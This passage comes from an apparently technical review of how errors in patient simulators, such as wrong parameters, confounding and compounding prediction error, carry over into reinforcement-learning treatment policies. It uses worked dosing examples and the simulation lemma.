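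Fonseca and colleagues' main example is a simulated ecosystem of grass, sheep and wolves, chosen because immune cells hunt microbes much as wolves hunt sheep. The task was to find the removal rates that would leave half as many wolves and 10% more sheep while removing as few animals as possible. An exhaustive search in the large model found that the best rates were about 0.83% of the sheep and 0.45% of the wolves per time step. The team then checked how close several small models came to these rates. Some used equations that followed the known mechanism, and others used general-purpose formulas.

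The form of the equations mattered less than the data used to fit them. Small models fitted only to runs without removals gave worse answers than the same models fitted to runs that included removals. The researchers had used higher removal rates in those runs than they expected the solution to need, so that the answer would lie within the range of the data. The same reasoning should apply to RL, because a policy in training tries many doses, and a surrogate fitted only to standard treatment must extrapolate to predict the effects of most of them.

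The form of the equations mattered more in a harder example, a network of chemical reactions with five substances and four enzymes. The best rate for supplying the raw material was 0.7 molecules per time step. One small model that used general power-law formulas came close to this rate, but several others had no optimum in the range where they could be solved. A user can see that such a model has failed, but could not tell from a surrogate alone that its clear optimum was in the wrong place.

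Both examples are toy models without patient data, and Fonseca and colleagues optimised them with classical control theory instead of RL. *SMRS* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for surrogate models, notes that this work provides no explicit measure of its uncertainty. For a treatment trained on the small model, the error in the prediction has two parts:

$$\text{small} - \text{patient} = (\text{small} - \text{large}) + (\text{large} - \text{patient})$$

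The small model's difference from the large model and the large model's difference from the patient can add up or partly cancel. Researchers can measure the first at any time by running the chosen treatment in both models. Measuring the second takes data from patients, because the large model can differ from the patient even when the two models match closely.

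## Kinds of error in a fitted patient model

When a simulator's predictions differ from what a patient does, the remedy depends on the cause. Collecting more of the same data reduces some errors but not others. The usual check compares the model with held-out records, from patients set aside before the fitting. This check can miss several kinds of error, and a simulator can contain more than one kind at once.

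| Kind of error | Would more data of the same kind remove it? | Would held-out records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | Yes if the sample was too small, no if it came from the wrong population | Only if the held-out patients resemble future ones |
| Unidentifiable parameters | Rarely | No |
| Misspecified equations | No | Only if the misfit shows at the recorded doses |
| Omitted variability | No, the model needs another term | Yes, if researchers check the spread of the predictions |
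| Extrapolation to untried doses | No | No |
| Confounding by indication | No | No |
| Wrong link between marker and outcome | No | Not from the marker alone |

### Wrong parameters

A model has parameter error when its equations suit the patient but the numbers in them don't. For example, trastuzumab is an antibody for cancers that overproduce the protein HER2. In *Population pharmacokinetic and covariate analyses of intravenous trastuzumab (Herceptin®)*, patients with advanced gastric cancer cleared the drug faster than patients with metastatic breast cancer, so their lowest level between doses was 30.5% lower. The same equations can describe both groups with different clearance values. A simulator that used the breast cancer value for gastric patients would predict a lowest level about 44% too high. Nobody knows the physiological reason for the difference, so a modeller could not have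 worked out the correction in advance.

Data from more breast cancer patients would make the breast cancer value more precise, but that value would still be wrong for gastric cancer patients. Intensive care has a similar problem, because many of its simulators are built from MIMIC, a database of records from one Boston hospital. Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), in *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, warn that this sampling bias is likely to carry over into any simulator built from MIMIC. Held-out MIMIC patients come from the same hospital, so testing a simulator on them can't reveal the bias.

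### Parameters the data cannot identify

A parameter is unidentifiable when very different values of it fit the data about equally well. *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (2026) distinguishes two forms. A model lacks structural identifiability if several parameter sets would remain possible even with perfect, noise-free data. It lacks practical identifiability if perfect data would determine the parameters but the sparse, noisy data from a clinic do not. Many cardiovascular models are structurally identifiable but not practically identifiable.

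The neutrophil model can fail the structural test if a hospital measures neutrophils but never the drug concentration. If the clearance, the volume of distribution and the patient's sensitivity all double, the drug concentration halves at every moment and its effect on the marrow stays the same. No number of blood counts can distinguish the two versions of the patient. This is harmless while the simulator predicts only neutrophils. If it also predicts nerve damage from the drug concentration, that concentration could be wrong by a factor of two. A few measurements of the concentration would solve the problem.

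The timing of the samples can cause a practical failure. For the two patients in the previous section with clearances of 5 and 2.5 litres per hour, the concentrations fifteen minutes after the injection differ by only about 1%. With a laboratory error of 10%, telling the patients apart would take roughly 250 samples at that time, even if the volume were known exactly, whereas a single sample after twelve hours is usually enough.

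A modeller can use the profile likelihood to check how well the data constrain a parameter. They fix that parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time and look at how much the fit worsens. If it hardly worsens over a wide range, the data constrain the parameter only weakly. Testing on held-out records doesn't reveal this problem, because all the candidate parameter sets predict those records about equally well.

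*Towards a physics-informed multiscale digital twin for precision medicine in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) warns that a detailed digital twin may have more parameters than any realistic dataset from one person can determine. Some must then come from group data, laboratory experiments or assumption. In *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics*, Escorihuela-Altaba (2026) used data from 192 people with type 1 diabetes to rank the parameters of a glucose model by their influence on its output and test how well the model predicted when only the most influential ones were fitted to each person. Fitting fewer parameters is faster and more stable, but any error in the fixed parameters remains, and the fitted ones may shift to compensate.

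### Keeping a range of plausible parameters

Another approach is to keep many plausible parameter sets, as Maier and colleagues did with their particles. *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference* (Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simplified version of the UVA/Padova glucose model. The twin estimates 17 numbers from 22 hours of glucose sensor readings taken every five minutes. Eight are physiological parameters, such as insulin sensitivity, and nine describe the patient's state when the readings begin, including how much food is still in the stomach.

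The researchers drew sets of these 17 parameters from a plausible range and ran the equations until they had 5,000 realistic glucose curves. They then trained a neural network to infer the parameters behind each curve. For a new curve, the network gives a probability distribution over the parameters, from which they drew 1,000 candidate sets. This takes about three seconds. The established method, ReplayBG, takes about 46 minutes because it runs Markov chain Monte Carlo separately for every patient.

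On 50 simulated test curves, the network's 95% ranges contained the true value 96.5% of the time, compared with 23.25% for ReplayBG. ReplayBG fitted the first day's readings more closely, with an average error of 6.73% against the network's 12.60%, but it did so with the wrong parameters. The next day, its error was 20.20%, against 14.84% for the network.

The coverage figures overstate the network's advantage over ReplayBG. ReplayBG assumes that the patient starts in a steady state, with no recent meals or insulin doses, but the test curves could start at any moment. It compensated for the wrong starting state by shifting the physiological parameters, and then gave narrow ranges around the shifted values. The test conditions favored the network, because its test curves came from the same equations and parameter range as its training curves. Hoang and colleagues didn't test the network on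 real patients, for whom wrong equations could make its ranges as overconfident as ReplayBG's were here.

### Misspecified equations

Misspecified equations are wrong whatever their parameters. In the one-compartment model, a drug's half-life is about $0.69\,V/CL$, which doesn't depend on the dose. But *Mechanistic considerations for the use of monoclonal antibodies for cancer therapy* gives half-lives for trastuzumab that range from 1.1 days at a dose of 10 mg to 23 days at 500 mg. No single clearance can produce both. A likely explanation is that some of the drug binds to HER2 and the body then removes the two together. This route saturates at high concentrations, so the model needs a second elimination term:

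$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\frac{CL}{V}\,A - \frac{V_{max}\,C}{K_m + C}$$

$V_{max}$ is the fastest rate at which the second route can remove the drug, and $K_m$ is the concentration at which it reaches half that rate. This route can remove most of the drug at low concentrations, but it removes a relatively small share at high concentrations because it is already near its maximum rate.

Suppose a modeller fits the one-compartment model to data from 500 mg doses only. The fit may look acceptable, and testing it on held-out patients given the same dose would seem to confirm it. For a 10 mg dose, the model would predict that 81% of the drug remains after a week, whereas the true half-life at that dose, 1.1 days, leaves about 1%. Data from more patients on 500 mg would make the modeller more confident in the wrong equation. Glucose models can also have the wrong form at low blood sugar, and the model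 Hoang and colleagues used has an extra term that strengthens insulin's effect in that range.

### Extrapolation to untried doses

A simulator extrapolates when it predicts the effect of a dose that no similar patient in the data received. Such a prediction may still be accurate. The two-term trastuzumab equation might predict an untried dose well, and the one-compartment equation might be good enough as long as everyone stays on 500 mg. But nobody can check an extrapolated prediction against the records, because held-out patients received the same doses as everyone else, and new records from the same clinicians will mostly add more of those doses.

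Data from only a few patients can mislead a model as much as having no data. GYMIC, a sepsis simulator, uses a neural network trained on MIMIC records and offers 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Some treatments appeared only a few times in the data, always with a good outcome. According to Liventsev and colleagues, these became "silver bullets" that guaranteed recovery in the simulator, although they are risky in reality. Chance alone can produce this pattern. If 70% of patients survive a treatment, three patients given it will all survive about a third of the time. More records would correct the error only if clinicians kept using the treatment.

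### Variability that the model leaves out

A model can be right on average and still omit measurement noise, changes from day to day or differences between patients. Suppose a patient's clearance falls from 5 to 4 litres per hour for one treatment cycle. A 100 mg dose then gives an exposure of 25 mg·h/L instead of 20, and the added risk of toxicity is real. Population models can represent such changes with a second random term:

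$$CL_{ik} = CL_{TV}\,e^{\eta_i + \kappa_{ik}}$$

The new term $\kappa_{ik}$ is a temporary difference that applies only on occasion $k$, whereas $\eta_i$ is lasting. The population analysis of trastuzumab left out the temporary term, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the residual error. They argue that the omission doesn't affect their predictions of exposure, which rest on typical values and lasting differences between patients. The omission would matter more in a training simulator, where the same change would appear as measurement error. The reading would be 25, but the simulated patient's true exposure would still be 20, with no added toxicity. A policy trained there would learn to underreact to high readings.

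Researchers can detect missing variability by checking the spread of a model's predictions against held-out records. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, trained a neural network on MIMIC records to predict how patients' conditions develop. At first, its 80% prediction ranges for 14 measurements three days ahead contained only 65.5% of the actual values. Recalibration on separate patients raised this to 81.4%.

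*DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, shows how much variability can matter to RL. It made four existing simulators more realistic in steps, first varying the patients' parameters, then adding noise to the observations, then hiding some of the observations. The table shows the best average score that any of up to 12 algorithms achieved. Each row has its own scale.

| Simulated treatment | Original | Varied patients | Noise added | Missing values added |
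|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 370.6 | 170.0 | 134.4 | 132.3 |
| Chemotherapy with radiotherapy | 160.9 | 136.3 | 139.9 | 124.7 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Insulin | 170.6 | −144.6 | −151.6 | −150.8 |

In the chemotherapy simulator, the best of the simple baselines (random doses, no drug and the maximum dose) scored about 60 in every setting. The best algorithm's lead over it fell from 308 points to 74 once the patients varied and the readings were noisy. The standard deviation of the algorithm's score rose from 18 to 375 once the patients varied, so the policy must have done very badly for some of them. With insulin, every algorithm scored below zero once the patients varied.

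Luo and colleagues describe a consistent decline, but their results for chemotherapy with radiotherapy are mixed. One algorithm improved from 87 to 133 when the patients varied. The declines also don't measure how much worse a policy would perform on real patients. Some of the varied patients may have been impossible to treat well, in which case even a perfect policy would have scored lower.

### Confounding by indication

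Confounding is the hardest of these errors to detect, because a confounded model can predict the records very well. In an invented example, half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and clinicians give the high dose to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The high dose lowers the death rate in both groups, but the database doesn't record severity.

| | Deaths on low dose | Deaths on high dose |
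|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 10% of 450 | 5% of 50 |
| Severe cases | 50% of 50 | 40% of 450 |
| All patients, as the database shows them | 14% | 36.5% |

A simulator learned from this database would predict a 14% death rate on the low dose and 36.5% on the high one. Both figures would match held-out records, since the same clinicians treated those patients, and a million more records would not change them. A policy trained in the simulator would give everyone the low dose, with a predicted death rate of 14%. In reality 30% would die, compared with 25% under the clinicians and 22.5% if everyone received the high dose.

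The simulator goes wrong in how it weights the severity groups. For a dose $a$ and severity $s$, it learns

$$P(\text{death} \mid a) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid a, s)\,P(s \mid a)$$

but the effect of giving everyone that dose is

$$P(\text{death if all receive } a) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid a, s)\,P(s)$$

The first formula uses the mix of severities among patients who received the dose, while the second uses the mix among all patients. The modeller could calculate the second if the database recorded severity. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for a sequence of treatments, known as the g-formula. Running a learned simulator forward one decision at a time approximates this formula.

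A model fitted to patient records can estimate treatment effects only under three conditions. Among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome (exchangeability). Some patients with each relevant history must have received each treatment under consideration (positivity). The treatment in the records must also be the same as the one the policy would give (consistency). Fan and colleagues point out that if either of the first two fails, the simulator reproduces past treatment choices instead of treatment effects. We cannot tell whether the conditions hold from how accurately the model predicts outcomes under the old treatment.

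Li and colleagues' intensive-care model predicts death in hospital accurately, but they state that it learns associations under past care rather than causal effects. Its AUROC is 0.937, so about 94% of the time it gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. They use the model to study queues for beds and staff, a question that depends much less on knowing what a different treatment would do.

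Some of a fitted patient model's accuracy can come from clinicians' judgement. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 common laboratory tests in two hospitals, which found that for 86% of the tests, the order alone was associated with patient survival. Clinicians order tests when they suspect a problem, so the order helps to predict what happens next. If a policy took over the ordering, an order would no longer reflect a clinician's suspicion.

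Equation-based models can be confounded too. *Population pharmacokinetic and exposure–response analysis for trastuzumab* discusses the hypothesis that people with more severe disease clear antibodies faster. If so, the sickest patients would have the lowest exposure even when everyone receives the same dose, and a curve of survival against exposure would overstate the benefit of extra drug. The resulting error in the simulator is similar to the one caused by confounding by indication, although no clinician chose the exposure. A trial that randomized patients to different doses would avoid both problems.

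### The link between marker and outcome

A simulator can correctly predict a marker that is a poor guide to what happens to the patient. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving fluids aggressively in sepsis may restore blood pressure but increase the risk of kidney failure or fluid in the lungs. A policy rewarded for blood pressure alone would give too much fluid even if the simulator predicted every blood pressure reading correctly. More blood pressure data, whether for training or testing, wouldn't expose the mistake.

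The simulator that Wu and colleagues built from 20,092 intensive-care stays predicts both the next readings and longer-term outcomes. This is an improvement on predicting the next readings alone, but the link between treatment and outcome still comes from routine records, so confounding can affect it. When Wu and colleagues let general-purpose language models consult the simulator before choosing a treatment, the models sometimes chose treatments that improved short-term readings but worsened later outcomes.

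### Equations, health records and hybrids

Simulators built from equations rely on assumptions to extrapolate. The one-compartment model gives an answer for any dose because someone assumed that clearance is constant, but the assumption is written down, so a pharmacologist can question it. Simulators written by hand can also contain their makers' beliefs about good treatment. Virtu-ALS, a program for training emergency staff, treats any action that departs from the standard protocol as a mistake and doesn't carry it out, so an RL policy trained there could not learn anything better than the protocol.

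Simulators learned from health records, such as GYMIC or the sepsis twin EHR-MPC, don't need a complete theory of the disease. This is an advantage in sepsis, where no one has equations as dependable as those for drug clearance. But because the records reflect past prescribing, the simulators inherit clinicians' biases and have little data on rare treatments.

Hybrids combine the two, often by adding a neural network to the equations:

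$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{\text{equations}}(x, u) + g_{\text{network}}(x, u)$$

where $x$ is the patient's state and $u$ the treatment. The network can correct misspecified equations wherever there are enough data, and the equations make physiologically impossible predictions less likely. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that pharmacokinetic models combining neural networks with differential equations predict responses to new dosing schedules better than other machine-learning models do. They also caution that a hybrid takes on the assumptions and identifiability problems of its equations. At untried doses the network has nothing to learn from, and if the records are confounded, it can learn the confounded pattern as a correction. Even so, a hybrid seems a sensible choice when part of the physiology is well understood.

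Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used hybrids in *MedGym* to measure how much worse a policy performs when its training model leaves out differences between patients. They fitted a separate sepsis model to each of 770 patients in MIMIC and clustered patients whose models predicted each other well. They then trained policies on individual, cluster and population models and tested them all on the individual simulators of 70 patients left out of the cluster and population models. The outcome was SOFA, an organ failure score in which higher is worse.

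With fixed treatment times, the average score after 96 hours was 5.6 for the individual policies, 6.6 for the cluster policies and 7.3 for the population policies. The cluster policy beat the population policy in 71.4% of patients, and in 65.7% when the policies could also choose the time of the next decision. As with givinostat, the individual policies' result is a best case, because each was tested on the simulator it was trained on.

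The advantage of clusters was less consistent elsewhere. With flexible timing, the cluster policies kept lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, at a safe level 88% of the time, compared with 89% for the population policies. In a smaller test on ten patients with low blood pressure, the cluster policy kept pressure above the safe minimum for longer than the population policy did in only five or six patients, depending on the timing. Results for policies trained on fixed datasets varied with the algorithm.

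Wang and colleagues assigned the test patients to clusters using models fitted to their recorded hospital course, so a clinician couldn't assign a new patient this way at admission. The test simulators were also fitted to records of one course of treatment per patient, so the comparison can't detect confounding that the training and test models share.

For the one patient Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the cluster model's prediction error was only 7% lower than the population model's, but the policies trained on the two models differed much more. With flexible timing, the patient's average SOFA score was 5.6 under the cluster policy and 8.6 under the population policy.

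## How model error becomes error in the learned policy

The harm a simulator's errors do to the learned policy depends more on where they occur and how long treatment lasts than on their average size.

### One wrong clearance

Suppose the simulator has a clearance of 5 litres per hour, the real patient has a clearance of 4, and the target exposure is 100 mg·h/L. Exposure is dose divided by clearance, so the policy learns to give 500 mg. In the patient, that dose produces an exposure of 125. Suppose also that the risk of severe toxicity follows

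$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{exposure}-120)/10}}$$

The risk of toxicity is about 12% at the intended exposure of 100 and about 62% at 125. A modest error in clearance raises the risk about fivefold because the target lies just below the steep part of the toxicity curve.

An error in the other direction is less harmful, at least in terms of toxicity. A patient with a clearance of 6 reaches an exposure of 83 and has a risk of about 2%. If half of patients have a clearance of 4 and the other half 6, the simulator's value of 5 is the correct average. But giving everyone 500 mg leads to an average risk of 32%, not the 12% expected at a clearance of 5, because the added risk in the first group far outweighs the reduction in the second.

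A policy that measures exposure can correct the mistake. If the reading is 125 after a dose of 500 mg, the next dose should be 500 × 100/125 = 400 mg, which brings the real exposure to 100. This requires only a reliable measurement and a rule for rescaling, not a better simulator. If the reading is noisy, a careful policy corrects only part of the error. For instance, if it estimates the clearance as halfway between 4 and 5 on a logarithmic scale, the next dose is 447 mg and the risk is still 31%.

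Delayed toxicity weakens this correction. Many hospitals don't measure drug levels, so the policy may be able to correct the dose only after toxicity appears, which can take weeks. Suppose toxicity appears only after the third dose, and the risk at each dose is independent. A patient who receives 500 mg three times then has a 95% chance of at least one episode of severe toxicity. Correcting the dose after the first measurement would lower that only to 71%, because the patient has already received the first dose. Giving the right dose from the start would lower it to 32%.

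Waiting for harm is also a poor way to learn about the patient. After one 500 mg dose, 38% of patients with a clearance of 4 have no severe toxicity, and a policy could wrongly treat the absence of toxicity as a reason to continue.

The example contains two errors that are easy to confuse. The simulator predicts a 12% risk for the 500 mg dose when the true risk is 62%, so it misestimates the policy's value. The policy also has regret, because 400 mg would have been better. The two errors happen to be the same size here, but if a simulator overstated the risk of every dose by ten percentage points, all its values would be wrong and a policy trained in it could still choose the right dose.

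### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard result connecting errors in a simulator's one-step predictions to the error in a policy's value. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the original version in 2002.

Take a fixed policy. Let $J$ be its value in real patients and $\hat J$ its value in the simulator, and suppose that the simulator gives the right reward for each state and dose, so only its transitions are wrong. The proof comes from *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) and uses imaginary courses of treatment that begin in the simulator and end in the real patient. Let $W_j$ be the expected return when the first $j$ transitions come from the simulator and all later ones from the patient. Then $W_0$ is $J$, and $W_j$ approaches $\hat J$ as $j$ grows, so

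$$\hat J - J = (W_1 - W_0) + (W_2 - W_1) + (W_3 - W_2) + \dots$$

Each bracket compares two courses that differ in a single transition. In both $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$, the simulator produces the first $j$ transitions, which lead to some state $s_j$ and dose $a_j$. The next transition comes from the patient in $W_j$ and from the simulator in $W_{j+1}$. After that, the patient takes over in both. The difference is therefore

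$$W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{\,j+1}\; \mathbb{E}\big[e(s_j,a_j)\big], \qquad e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big[\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, v(s')$$

where $\hat p$ and $p$ are the simulated and real probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $v(s')$ is the value that a real patient would collect from $s'$ onward. Adding up all the brackets gives

$$\hat J - J = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d}\,\big[e(s,a)\big]$$

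Here $\hat d$ is the mix of states and doses that the policy visits in the simulator, with later visits discounted. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of the weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$

This equation is exact, and Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) use it in *MOPO* as the starting point for a training method that penalises uncertain predictions. The equation also shows that an error adds nothing to the gap if it occurs in a state the policy never visits in the simulator, or if the predicted and true next states are equally good for the patient. In the toxicity example, underpredicting exposure by 25 changes the predicted risk by less than half a percentage point when the true exposure is 65, but by 50 points when it is 125.

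Errors can also cancel. If the simulator is too optimistic in one state and too pessimistic in another, $\hat J$ may be close to $J$ even though many individual predictions are wrong.

A mirror version in *MoMA* (2024) averages over the states that the policy would visit in reality and weights the errors by the simulator's future values. Neither version lets a researcher calculate the gap from the simulator alone, because the first requires the true future values and the second requires the states the policy would visit in reality.

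### How large the gap can be

To get an upper limit on the gap, suppose that every reward lies between 0 and $R$. The future value $v$ then lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose also that the *total variation* between the simulated and real next states is at most $\varepsilon$. This means that for any event, such as "the patient reaches grade 4", the two probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Shifting a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the worst state to the best changes the average future value by at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$, so

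$$|\hat J - J| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps at which an error can happen, and the other from how much future value each error can affect. An error in the reward is less serious because it affects only the step on which it happens, so a reward error of at most $\varepsilon_R$ adds at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$.

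The limit so far applies to a policy chosen in advance. Training picks the policy that does best in the simulator. Call it $\hat\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is best for real patients. Its regret is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the simulator. The first bracket is how much the simulator undervalues a good treatment, and the last is how much it overvalues the chosen one. Both are value gaps, so the regret is at most twice the limit above. If training stops short of the simulator's best policy, the shortfall is added to that bound.

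With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the value gap is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, which is a useful guarantee. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound rises to 99 out of a possible 100, and the bound on regret is 198, more than any policy could lose. So a simulator that gets every transition right to within one percentage point comes with almost no guarantee over a long course of treatment.

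Part of the problem lies in the proof. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the classical argument allows the simulator to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than 100%. They instead track how much of the simulated and real distributions still overlaps. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which can never fall below zero. With correct rewards and $R = 1$, this gives

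$$|\hat J - J| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

They also give a version for courses of fixed length without discounting, which fits many treatments more closely. The table compares both versions, at an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with the classical limit. The last two rows have the same number of decisions as the paclitaxel and prostate cancer simulations, with at most one point per decision.

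| Course of treatment | Highest possible value | Classical limit on the gap | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 6 decisions | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 65 decisions | 65 | 20.8 | 17.0 |

A 1% error per step would matter little over six cycles of paclitaxel, but it could account for a quarter of the total value over 65 months of prostate cancer treatment. This comparison depends on the length of a step. An error of 1% a month is much smaller per day, so splitting each month into daily decisions wouldn't make the same simulator less reliable.

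Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches their limit, so better mathematics can't shrink the last column. In a medical version, patients in the simulator stay well forever, while real patients have a 1% chance each month of an irreversible relapse. With one point for every month spent well and $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy is worth 100 in the simulator and about 50 in reality. The lemma gives the same gap. The error at each step is a 1% chance of losing a future worth about 50, or about 0.5, and multiplying by $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$ gives 49.7. A risk that small could easily go undetected in a record of a few hundred patient-months.

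*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, in practice, improvements have to come from what the simulator is trained to get right. The worst case is a warning about rare, permanent harms. It shouldn't be treated as a forecast for every simulator, because errors usually differ in direction and most are reversible.

### When the equations are deterministic

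Total variation works badly for many drug models. If the simulator predicts an exposure of exactly 100 and the patient's exposure is exactly 100.1, the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation is 1. It would also be 1 if the patient's exposure were 200. The lemma's limit is then useless even when the simulator's prediction is very close.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) recommends the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. For two exact predictions, it is the difference between them, 0.1 in the first case and 100 in the second. Yu and colleagues show that the error term $e(s,a)$ is at most this distance multiplied by the steepest slope of the future value. The toxicity curve above rises by at most 2.5 percentage points per unit of exposure,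 so an exposure error of 25 can change the risk by at most 62.5 points, compared with the actual change of 50 points. The bound is usable only if the steepest slope is known, an assumption that Yu and colleagues concede is generally impossible to verify in their setting.

The problem affects one of the few results written for a medical simulator. Xie and colleagues prove a version of the lemma for wrong parameters. They assume that a change in the parameters shifts the starting state, the transitions and the rewards by at most $L$ times the size of the change. The value of any policy over $T$ decisions, with at most $\bar r$ points per decision, then changes by at most

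$$L\,T\left(1 + \frac{\bar r\,(T+1)}{2}\right) \times \text{(size of the parameter change)}$$

For 65 monthly decisions worth up to one point each, the multiplier is $2{,}210\,L$. No policy can collect more than 65 points, so the result is informative only if $L$ times the parameter change is below about 0.03. A more basic difficulty is that Xie and colleagues measure the shift in transitions by total variation, but their tumour equations are deterministic. A tiny change in the growth rate gives a slightly different tumour and a total variation of 1, so no finite $L$ satisfies the assumption. The result does apply to simulators with enough random variation for neighbouring predictions to overlap.

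### Errors that grow and errors that fade

A simulator makes a long prediction by feeding each predicted state back in as the next starting point. An error on the first day therefore becomes part of the input on the second. Whether it grows depends on the physiology. Asadi and colleagues show that if each one-step prediction is off by at most $\Delta$, then after $n$ steps of a fixed treatment plan the error is at most

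$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

Here $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two patients who receive the same treatment. If $K$ is below 1, differences shrink and the total error levels off at $\Delta/(1-K)$. If $K$ is above 1, the error can grow exponentially.

Drug elimination shrinks errors in the simulated drug concentration over time. With a clearance of 5 litres per hour and a volume of 50 litres, 9% of the drug in the body today remains tomorrow, and so does 9% of any error in the simulator's starting concentration. After two days, less than 1% of that error is left. Even if the simulator makes a new error of $\Delta$ every day, the total never exceeds about $1.1\,\Delta$. Asadi and colleagues also show that when $K$ is below one half and the reward changes smoothly with the state, the value gap grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$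 rather than its square.

Tumour growth, by contrast, amplifies errors. With the growth rate that Xie and colleagues use, a small population of resistant prostate cancer cells grows by about 40% a month when it has no competition. An error in the number of resistant cells grows at the same rate. If the simulator adds a new error of $\Delta$ every month, the total error after a year can reach about $143\,\Delta$.

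The treatment policy affects this growth. Adaptive therapy preserves sensitive cells, which hold back the resistant ones, and this also keeps errors in the estimated number of resistant cells from growing. Predictions for adaptive therapy should therefore be more stable in this respect than predictions for continuous treatment with the same equations.

The formula assumes a treatment plan fixed in advance, but a policy reacts to what it observes. This can reduce errors, as when the policy in the first example measured the exposure and rescaled the dose, but it can also make them worse. In the pilot trial of abiraterone, clinicians paused the drug when PSA fell below half of its pretreatment level. If PSA is at 49% of the pretreatment level in the simulated patient and 51% in the real one, the rule pauses treatment only for the simulated patient. A month later the two may be quite different,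 even though they were almost identical before the decision.

*PatientWM* (Kan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast errors grow in intensive care. It trained a neural network to predict how patients' conditions change in six-hour steps, given the treatments in their records. On MIMIC-III, the average error in laboratory values, on a normalised scale, rose as follows.

| Hours ahead | 6 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
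|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.325 | 0.389 | 0.443 | 0.497 |

After 16 steps the error was about 1.5 times the one-step error. It would have been 16 times if equal errors had added up. The body regulates many of these values, which tends to bring wrong predictions back toward the true values. But an average can include patients for whom the prediction was badly wrong. And because Kan and colleagues used the recorded treatments, the figures don't show how fast errors would grow under a new policy.

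How a simulator is trained also matters. Simulators are usually trained to predict one step ahead from a real patient's state, so training never exposes them to their own errors. *ChronoMedicalWorld* (2026) describes a model trained on longer predictions, in which each output becomes part of the next input. This made more difference to its long-range predictions than any single choice of network design. The approach seems well suited to RL, since the policy is trained only on the simulator's own outputs.

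### When the policy leaves the data

Researchers usually estimate a simulator's error on recorded patients, while the lemma averages it over the states the new policy reaches and the doses it chooses. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for error measured on records. Its limit has two parts, one for the average error in the data and one for how far the new policy departs from the policy that produced the data. More accurate predictions on the recorded patients reduce only the first part.

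The second part can be large even for a simple quantity such as drug exposure. *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* (2026) compares models trained on confounded data, in which each patient's dose depended on their response. For patients observed on 800 mg, one model overpredicted exposure at 350 mg by a median of 88%. Another, which represents each dose as a separate event, overpredicted it by 8%. A policy that used the first model to choose a lower dose for a target exposure would give patients only about half that exposure.

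Some treatment goals force the policy into states that the data cover poorly. Weaning a patient off a heart pump means lowering the pump's support, and *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* reports that data are sparse for unstable patients at low pump levels, presumably because clinicians avoid that combination. A weaning policy most needs accurate predictions in this situation, because it has to judge whether to turn the support back up.

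### Accuracy and the choice of treatment

If the location of an error matters so much, the simulator with the smallest average error may not be the best one for choosing a treatment. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026), short for "decision-targeted digital twins", makes this argument and proposes a way to train digital twins for decisions.

They use insulin treatment to illustrate the problem. Suppose a treatment plan scores a point for every glucose reading between 70 and 180 mg/dL. If the true glucose is 175 and the twin predicts 185, an error of 10 lowers the plan's score by a point. If the true glucose is 250 and the twin predicts 300, an error of 50 doesn't affect the score, because both values are out of range. A twin that makes many errors like the first can have a low average error and still rank treatment plans wrongly.

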